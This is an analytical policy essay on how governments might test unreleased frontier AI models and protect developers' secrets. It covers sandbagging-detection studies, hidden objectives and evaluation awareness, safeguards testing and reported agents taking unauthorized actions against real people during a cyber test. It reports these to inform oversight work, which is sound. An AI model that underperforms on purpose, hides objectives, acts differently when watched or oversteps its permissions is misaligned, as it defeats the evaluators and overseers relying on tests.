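The most careful comparison of methods, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), gave mixed results. It studied models that deliberately do badly on a test, which would make a dangerous model look harmless. Researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team fine-tuned five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. The blue team tried to identify those models using prompts, internal activations or further training, but couldn't do so reliably. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* counts ten methods in the evaluation.

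Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the task did consistently bring out the underperforming models' full ability, which prompting alone had not reliably done. Some of the honest models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. People had also trained the underperforming models to hold back, and a model that learned to do so by itself might behave differently.

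### The argument for giving less

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It lets evaluators test the real system with prompts, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper doesn't settle when an evaluator needs more access. Its argument is useful for scrutinizing agencies as well as developers, because an agency that asks for the weights should be able to name the test it couldn't run without them.

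Many tests of dangerous capabilities need only prompts. UK AISI's cyber test "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. Evaluators give the model a goal and some tools and count how many steps it completes, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

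More attempts would improve such a test far more than deeper access would. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent, a range that would narrow to 21 to 40 percent with 30 successes in 100 attempts. UK AISI also found that models kept making progress when it let them generate more text, up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An agency with limited bargaining power might therefore do better to ask for a larger token allowance than for a view of the model's internals.

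Even evaluators who can only send prompts collect output that a competitor could use for distillation. If they send 35,000 prompts a day for 30 days and each reply runs to 500 words, they collect about 525 million words.

Token probabilities can leak part of the model itself. The model uses the same weights in the final calculation of every set of probabilities, so a large number of sets can narrow down what those weights are. In 2024 work that Hurel and colleagues cite, Nicholas Carlini and others used a commercial language model's ordinary interface to recover a small part of the model, nowhere near a working copy. Providers then changed what their interfaces expose.

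The same problem is worse with internal access. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of the weights would do little harm, but that certain products of weights and activations might let somebody reconstruct the weights. A rule that evaluators may see "everything except the weights" could therefore fail to protect the weights. Casper and colleagues would let a developer object to a particular request and have someone settle the dispute, though a 30-day review leaves little time for appeals.

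Reduced-safeguard versions can also act against people outside the test. In one cyber challenge that UK AISI ran 122 times across several models, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 runs, or about 8 percent. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

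UK AISI had disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters to measure the model's underlying ability. But the agents also had live internet access, and according to OpenAI, nobody had told them explicitly how they could use it. UK AISI named this as a possible cause of the incident. The incident is therefore strong evidence against testing without safeguards on the open internet with unclear instructions, but only weak evidence against testing without safeguards in general.

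Governments also have a practical reason to limit the access they request. Access to American models remains voluntary, so a government that insists on the deepest access may get none before release. According to the Financial Times, Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that UK AISI didn't get before launch. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing the older Mythos 5 only after months of talks, TNW reported.

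### RUSI's framework

The RUSI paper is the most systematic attempt so far to match each depth of access to the protection it needs. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies, evaluators and governments. They use three access levels: AL1 for black-box access with basic documentation, AL2 for grey-box access, and AL3 for white-box access with comprehensive documentation.

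They then divide access into seven types, from queries to the computers that run the model, and rate each as a high, medium or low risk for a list of threats such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. A few of the ratings are surprising:

- Ordinary queries are a high risk for getting around the safeguards, though among the lowest risks overall.
- The evaluators' own results are a high risk for accidental exposure.
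- Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous type overall, ahead of permission to read them.

The last rating needs adjusting for a government test. Hurel and colleagues worry that someone could tamper with the model and affect everyone who later uses it. But an evaluator normally fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer deletes after the test, so any damage would be limited to that copy. For a model under review, reading the weights is probably the greater danger, because a theft can't be undone.

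For each threat, the paper lists technical, procedural and contractual protections and assigns them to the developer or to both sides. They include a check of the evaluator's security before access begins and a deadline, in hours, for telling the developer about any dangerous capability the evaluator discovers. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to request only the access each test requires.

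In an online summary of the paper, Hurel and colleagues go further and recommend: "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation." The ratings can't support this as a general rule. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is or how much harm it would do, so nobody can weigh it against the benefit of the test. The paper also doesn't estimate what evaluators miss with shallower access, or how well the protections work in practice. Hurel and colleagues invite others to test the ratings with real data.

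In some cases, following the rule would be a mistake. An agency with poor security might ask for a copy of a model that is good at hacking, even though it could run its test through the developer's interface. Refusing the copy would be safer, because a leak would give the model to people no safeguard could stop, which is the kind of outcome the test was meant to prevent.

The recommendation makes more sense as a rule that a developer objecting to a request must say which secret the requested function would expose, and then offer another way to run the same test. For example, Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could write their analysis on a mock version of the model, as in OpenMined's 2024 pilot, and submit it to run on the real one. Evaluators could also work at the developer's site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear plants. Security concerns would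 then usually change where and how the test runs, and would stop it only if no substitute existed.

The paper is about private evaluators, but its levels would be useful to governments too. If an agency and a developer agreed on them before a model was ready, they wouldn't have to spend the first week of the review period negotiating.

### Why evaluators hide their questions

Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. A single question about a nuclear weapon can reveal what the government knows, and a set of them can reveal what it fears. Evaluators also have to stop the developer from training the model on the test.

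Leaked questions raise a model's score on ordinary school-style tests, but they can lower it on a test of dangerous knowledge, where the developer wants a low score. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the model can answer 40. The developer has seen 30 typical questions, about 12 of which the model can answer, and trains it to refuse those. The score falls from 40 to 28 and the model looks safer, but a user who asks about the same subject in different words gets as much help as before. A developer might do this without meaning to if its servers store the evaluators' prompts and a later training run includes them.

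The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, has worked under these limits with Anthropic since April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. After a year of such tests, NNSA drew up a list of warning signs for dangerous nuclear conversations, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build a filter.

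NNSA couldn't share classified information to test the filter, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that NNSA had supplied, and NNSA checked the filter's answers. In this test, the filter caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. But artificial prompts tend to be tidier than what people really write, and when Anthropic ran the filter on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones, including discussions of news from the Middle East.

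A test of safeguards needs partial secrecy, because the developer can't repair a weakness it hasn't seen. The evaluators could disclose most of their successful attacks and withhold a few. If they find 20, they might disclose 15 and try the other five after the repair. If all five still work, the developer has probably blocked only the disclosed attacks without fixing the weakness.

Keeping questions hidden also prevents outsiders from judging whether they are any good. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about the classified US benchmark, which has no outside check to catch mistakes. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing questions after it replaces them, or by letting a cleared reviewer from another organization check the current ones.

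### Three tests and the access they need

Suppose a developer offers an unreleased model for a 30-day review, and the agency has three questions to answer. Each requires a different minimum level of access.

| Question | Least access | Custody |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model attack a company's network? | Prompts, replies and tools, with a reduced-safeguard version | Stays with the developer, unless the scenario is classified |
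| Do the safeguards hold? | The complete product, protections that can be switched off, filter scores and design notes | Stays with the developer |
| Does the model have hidden objectives? | Raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and training records | Stays with the developer, with evaluators on site or using a restricted interface |

None of the tests requires the government to have its own copy of the weights. Only the use of secret test questions might justify giving it one, and even then the tests could be run in a sealed environment instead.

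For the cyber test, the evaluators need a version of the model with reduced safeguards. They run the simulated network in their own sandbox, cut off from the internet, and connect it to the model on the developer's servers. Token probabilities and activations would add little, so the evaluators should negotiate for repeated attempts, a large token allowance, and a fingerprint of the weights so that they know which model they tested. If they suspect the model is holding back, they can ask the developer to fine-tune a copy on a few correct demonstrations and then repeat the test. That raises the access to grey-box, but the weights stay on the developer's servers.

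**The safeguards test.** A government copy of the model would be useless for this test without the developer's filters, since those are what the agency wants to test. The evaluators should start with an ordinary account that can be banned, to find out how far a real attacker would get before losing it. Then they can look for weaknesses faster with an account that shows the filter scores and never gets banned. They also need the helpful-only version to judge how serious a successful attack is, because an attack that gets past the filters but produces a useless answer is a much smaller problem than one that produces a working recipe.

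The second account deserves strict protection. Someone trying to get around the safeguards may find filter scores and design notes more useful than the model's answers, and the scores and notes stay useful as long as the developer keeps the same filters.

A hidden objective is an aim that a model acquired in training and pursues without revealing it. Prompts are a poor way to find one. If a model misbehaves only when it sees two specific words in order, and its vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible triggers. An agency that tested 35,000 pairs a day, one per prompt, would cover 0.04 percent of them in 30 days. The model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limitations of its own alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

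The evaluators therefore need to look inside the model, and they need training records to give them some idea of what to look for. They can run approved programs on the developer's servers and take out only the results. The developer should delete every version the evaluators fine-tune, because each is a new set of weights that may have lost its safeguards.

The case for deep access is strongest for this test, but there is also the least evidence that such access is enough. Even when it could inspect the models' internals, the blue team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* couldn't reliably identify the underperforming models. Before the review, the developer could therefore plant a known objective in one of several copies, as the red team did with underperformance, and see whether the evaluators identify that copy. If they can't, the agency should give little weight to their finding nothing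 in the real model.

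## How the law protects the developer's secrets

The law can discourage people from leaking an unreleased model during a government test, and can sometimes make the government pay if it leaks, but no court can make the model secret again. No US statute deals specifically with a model that a company lends to an agency, so a developer would have to rely on its agreement with the agency and on older laws about public records, officials' duties and claims against the government.

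### The access agreement

A written agreement is the developer's best protection because it can settle matters that no statute covers, such as who sees the logs and what the agency owes after a leak. Executive Order 14409 does not define its protections, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* warned developers to expect careful negotiation over trade secrets, weights and the list of recipients. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) predicted that the limits on government access to weights would matter a good deal to developers deciding whether to take part.

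Federal laboratories can sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a company. Each side contributes staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project, but the government can't give the company money. The confidentiality rules, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, depend on where the information came from:

- The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the company. This rule has no time limit.
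- The laboratory may protect the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential coming from the company. The agency can allow up to 30 years when the information, such as nuclear technology, needs that long to reach the market.

An evaluator's report would mostly count as a result of the joint work. Five years of protection is long enough for the report, since the model will be obsolete in two years, but the laboratory can choose not to protect the report.

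To use the rule against disclosure, a developer must show that it signed a CRADA, that the information was confidential, and that the laboratory got it through the joint work. NIST can sign such agreements because it runs laboratories, but a White House policy office almost certainly can't. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't specify whether the May 2026 agreements are CRADAs. AgentScout, a news aggregator, reports in *NIST CAISI Partners with OpenMined for Secure AI Evaluation Methods* (2026) that CAISI signed one with OpenMined. NIST wrote that the May agreements were drafted with "flexibility", and flexible promises are harder to enforce.

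Courts will enforce a clear confidentiality agreement. In 2008 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the government, held that the Air Force had breached a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with Spectrum Sciences and Software. The Air Force had given competitors the company's confidential information about equipment for assembling munitions.

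The statute forbids disclosure but doesn't set a security standard for the material a developer hands over. If hackers steal weights from a laboratory that never meant to disclose them, the developer would need to show that the laboratory broke a term of their agreement, such as a duty to encrypt the files or erase them by a certain date.

### Requests for government records

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government.

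The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because they found that doing so wouldn't cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected the harm test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

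A developer should be able to meet this standard for weights, since it guards them closely and would presumably get a promise of secrecy before sharing them. Submitting the weights voluntarily doesn't prevent this. If the developer hosts the test, the weights probably aren't agency records in the first place.

The test results have less protection from disclosure, because an agency's own findings didn't come from the developer. The agency could still withhold passages that reveal what the developer told it. Exemption 4 also allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn companies before releasing information that the companies have marked as confidential, and a company can sue to stop the release. It may have to defend confidentiality in court without the agency's help. In *Argus Leader*, the department gave up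 after losing at trial, and a trade association took the case to the Supreme Court.

FOIA governs what agencies release on request, so it offers nothing against a hacker.

The exemptions are already in dispute in a case about the review framework itself. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text on August 7, 2026, and sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The details of the refusal come from one small news site, Bot Mutiny, whose *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) relied on the government's letter and index.

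| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privileged advice and deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

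The government claimed business confidentiality only for the messages, arguing that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Protecting developers' secrets is therefore not among its stated reasons for withholding the framework. The framework's seven pages could hold general principles but hardly a technical standard for storing weights, which suggests that any detailed custody terms are in other documents.

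The national-security exemption covers only properly classified material, but TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that a White House spokesperson had earlier called the material unclassified. Officials can classify a document after it has been requested, though only under strict conditions. Unless they did so here, the exemption seems hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims.

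The 2015 cybersecurity statute protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) noted that the statute's liability protections were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. Developers would be unwise to rely on the statute to protect weights anyway, because weights aren't information about a threat.

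### When an official leaks a secret

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose business secrets learned on the job, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, and a convicted employee also loses the job. Prosecutors must prove that the employee got the information through official duties and that it concerned a company's secrets or operations. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court also required proof that the employee knew the information was confidential.

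An evaluator who sold a developer's filter scores to a rival would clearly violate the Trade Secrets Act, but one who carelessly reused a password probably wouldn't, even if a spy then stole the whole model. The act also doesn't cover most contractors. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the act, so enforcing it depends on the Justice Department's willingness to prosecute an official of its own government.

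Prosecutors can charge outside thieves with computer crime or economic espionage, and since 2016 the owner of a trade secret has been able to sue a thief in federal court. But the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. If a developer handed over its weights without written confidentiality terms, the thief's lawyers could argue that it hadn't taken such measures. Even with those terms, suing a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to recover much.

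### Making the government pay

The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess competitors' products or disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court decided Monsanto's claim according to the protection the law offered when the company submitted each set of data.

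| Date of submission | What the law promised | Possible claim to compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No explicit guarantee | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Explicit protection for trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Agency could later use or disclose the data under stated rules | No |

The company couldn't block the agency's use of the data as long as it could still seek payment. A developer whose secrets the government gave away would probably also have to seek payment, and would receive it long after a rival had the model.

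The strength of the developer's claim would depend on a written guarantee. If the terms allowed the agency to share the model with certain partners, the developer couldn't easily demand payment for that sharing later. It might reply that it had no real choice but to participate. A law-firm article on Mondaq supports this view, arguing that participation may be "closer to de facto mandatory". The Supreme Court had little sympathy for this argument in *Monsanto*. It was more receptive in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that growers could be made to exchange part of their crop for.

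A theft by hackers is much harder to fit into this law, because the government hasn't taken the secret for its own use. The developer would have to claim that the agency was negligent, and the Federal Tort Claims Act permits some such claims. One precedent is encouraging for developers. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let a drug company pursue its claim that the Food and Drug Administration had posted the company's trade secrets online. The agency couldn't defend the posting as a policy choice, because the law forbade it.

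An agency's decision to spend less on security may well count as a policy choice, for which the government is immune. The developer's case would be stronger if the agency had broken a specific rule, such as a written order to keep the server offline. The act also covers only what employees do within the scope of their jobs, so the government could argue that an evaluator who stole the weights for money was acting outside that scope.

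Victims of the 2015 theft of background-check records from the Office of Personnel Management received a $63 million settlement, but they sued under the Privacy Act, which protects individuals and gives companies no claim.

The developer's remaining protection is its contract with the government. In *Rick's Mushroom Service v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court rejected a company's claim because its cost-sharing agreement with the government gave it no right to money damages. A developer should therefore have that right written into its agreement. But an agency generally can't promise to cover unlimited losses, because federal law forbids it to commit money that Congress hasn't provided.

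A developer that refused to volunteer anything might end up with clearer protection. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require information from model makers. The act has a secrecy rule for information that companies must supply, and officials who willfully break it face criminal penalties. The president can override the rule on national defense grounds.

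### What classification would change

An agency can easily classify its own test questions and findings. It would have the strongest case for classifying a developer's weights while it controlled a copy, but classifying that copy probably wouldn't give it control of the developer's original.

Classification would bring accredited storage, cleared staff and much heavier penalties. The main offense for mishandling defense secrets carries up to ten years in prison. Classification would also give the agency firmer grounds for refusing public requests for the information. These protections would be valuable if the information were a working method of attacking a power grid.

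The developer would lose some control over its own work. If the agency classified a serious flaw in the model, most of the engineers who could repair it might lack the clearance to read about it, and foreign staff usually couldn't get one. The company also couldn't tell customers why it had delayed a release. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon designs can be restricted from the moment they exist, without an agency's decision, so a model's reply during testing might become a government secret on the developer's own server.

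Classification can also make a contract unenforceable. After the Navy canceled the A-12 stealth aircraft, its builders argued that the government had withheld knowledge they needed to finish it. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that courts couldn't decide that claim without exposing military secrets, and it left both sides as they were before the suit. A developer might lose a claim over leaked weights in the same way if the proof were in classified logs.

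Federal rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can seldom tell whether officials have broken this rule. It would be better to classify an exploit and the questions that produced it, but not the number of people with access, the storage standard or the deletion date.

### The European Union can demand access

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to determine whether the developer is complying, if the documents it requested are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

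It obtains access in steps:

1. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Commission then sends a request that gives its legal basis, purpose and reasons, along with a deadline.
3. The developer provides access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

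For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit is €900 million. The article doesn't mention weights, but "further appropriate technical means" might cover a copy of them, though the Commission would have to justify asking for one when access through an interface was enough. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so these powers are an uncertain basis for testing a model that the developer hasn't released there.

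Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to keep the information they obtain confidential, expressly including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties are more definite than anything the US government has published about its own, though the article doesn't require a particular security level or a log that the developer can inspect.

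A developer can challenge the Commission in the EU courts and claim damages for a sufficiently serious breach of its rights. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for failing to protect the confidentiality of a man who had given it documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. He recovered only half his losses because he had been careless too. A developer whose model leaked through a hack would still have to prove that the Commission's own failure caused the damage.

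EU institutions must refuse public access to documents whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such balancing test.

### Britain relies on promises

UK AISI can't compel a developer to provide a model. The public record consists mainly of broad statements of cooperation and the companies' own accounts of the tests. Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for example, promises more sharing of technical information with the institute but isn't legally binding. No detailed confidentiality, storage or deletion terms for any particular model test are public.

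Ordinary law gives a developer's secrets some protection. A company can sue the British government for breach of confidence if officials misuse confidential information that it shared in circumstances creating a duty of confidence. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has an absolute exemption for information supplied by outside parties if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. A separate exemption for commercial interests is weaker because officials must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure.

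The National Security Act 2023 sets a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison for obtaining or disclosing trade secrets on behalf of a foreign power. As in the United States, the law can punish a thief whom the authorities can reach, but it doesn't help the developer if the thief is abroad.

### Who else may receive the model

CAISI lets evaluators from other agencies take part in its tests. The CRADA statute forbids a laboratory from disclosing a company's secrets but does not specify whether passing them to another agency counts as disclosure. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official could argue that the law authorizes sharing secrets for government work. The developer would do better to name the agencies that may receive its secrets in its agreement and require its consent for any others.

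Contractors need separate terms because the Trade Secrets Act mostly doesn't cover them. Federal procurement rules have long required advisory contractors that handle another company's secrets to agree with that company on protecting them. A direct agreement also helps because a developer can usually sue a contractor more easily than it can sue the United States.

The developer's control over trusted partners depends on who gives them the model. The executive order describes the developer releasing it to them. According to Techdirt's summary of Axios's reporting, the White House itself would share the models with agencies and corporate partners. A developer that supplies the model can give each partner an account and close it later. If the government forwards it instead, a partner's only confidentiality agreement might be with an agency, and the developer might not have a list of who has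 the model.

No public US rule settles whether the government may share a developer's secrets with allies. Conner lists whether the framework bars sharing with foreign governments as an open question. The EU rule is clearer. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries. Developers can't veto these exchanges, but each must be necessary and covered by an arrangement between the two sides that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

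### Who reports a breach

Incident rules mostly require a custodian to alert other parts of its own government. None of the rules in this table gives the developer a clear right to be notified of stolen weights within a fixed time.

| Custodian | Who hears about a serious cyber incident | Notice to the developer | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agency | CISA, normally within an hour; Congress within seven days if the incident is major | No general duty for business secrets | The United States, if a contract, negligence or takings claim succeeds |
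| European Commission | The EU's cybersecurity service, with an early warning within 24 hours | No deadline in Article 78 | The EU, for a sufficiently serious breach |
| UK AISI | The data protection regulator within 72 hours, if personal data is at risk | No published deadline for models | The British government, if a confidence or negligence claim succeeds |

The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 for agent incidents don't close the gap. ExecutiveGov reports that the steps include notifying the government, which helps little if the government is the custodian. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should set up channels for outsiders to report problems and use independent external auditors. A developer that found its own weights for sale could at least use such a reporting channel. The AI Incident Reporting Act,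 a bill in Congress, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, according to De Mooy.

An agreement could set the missing deadline, for example by requiring the agency to preserve the logs and tell the developer within 24 hours of suspecting unauthorized access, even before confirming it. That would give the developer time to close accounts, change keys and warn partners. The agency may object that an early warning could alert the intruder or expose an intelligence source. A named, cleared contact at the company would reduce those risks.

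### Who checks the government

The developer has good reasons to keep its model out of public files, and fewer companies would volunteer for evaluation if agencies leaked their secrets. But the same confidentiality can hide an agency's mistakes. The developer might not expose them, because it needs the agency's goodwill for its next release and may not want investors to know that a copy of its most valuable product is missing.

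Public records requests are too slow to catch a problem during a review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog in fiscal 2025 and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department, almost six times the length of a 30-day review. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the framework records "is measured in weeks". The government refused the request after 84 days.

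Congress has stronger rights, since agencies cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from it. Committees can issue subpoenas, and the Government Accountability Office can examine agency records on Congress's behalf. Developers may fear leaks from Congress, but a committee can check custody with the access list, the logs and the deletion record, without needing the weights.

Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, may be better placed to read the raw logs. The Commerce Department and the NSA both have one. The defense secretary can stop some investigations on national-security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress. The Information reported that CAISSI's senior officials might move to the White House, which has no inspector general. If they do, decisions about access could fall outside the Commerce inspector general's usual jurisdiction.

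Courts can examine disputed documents privately and restrict who sees them, so they can protect a trade secret without relying on the agency's description of the file. But they act only when someone brings a case, and a developer that never learns of a breach can't bring one. An employee might be the only person who can report the breach. Federal trade-secret law protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Classified information has separate reporting channels, usually through an inspector general or the intelligence committees, and an evaluator would need to know about them before the test starts.
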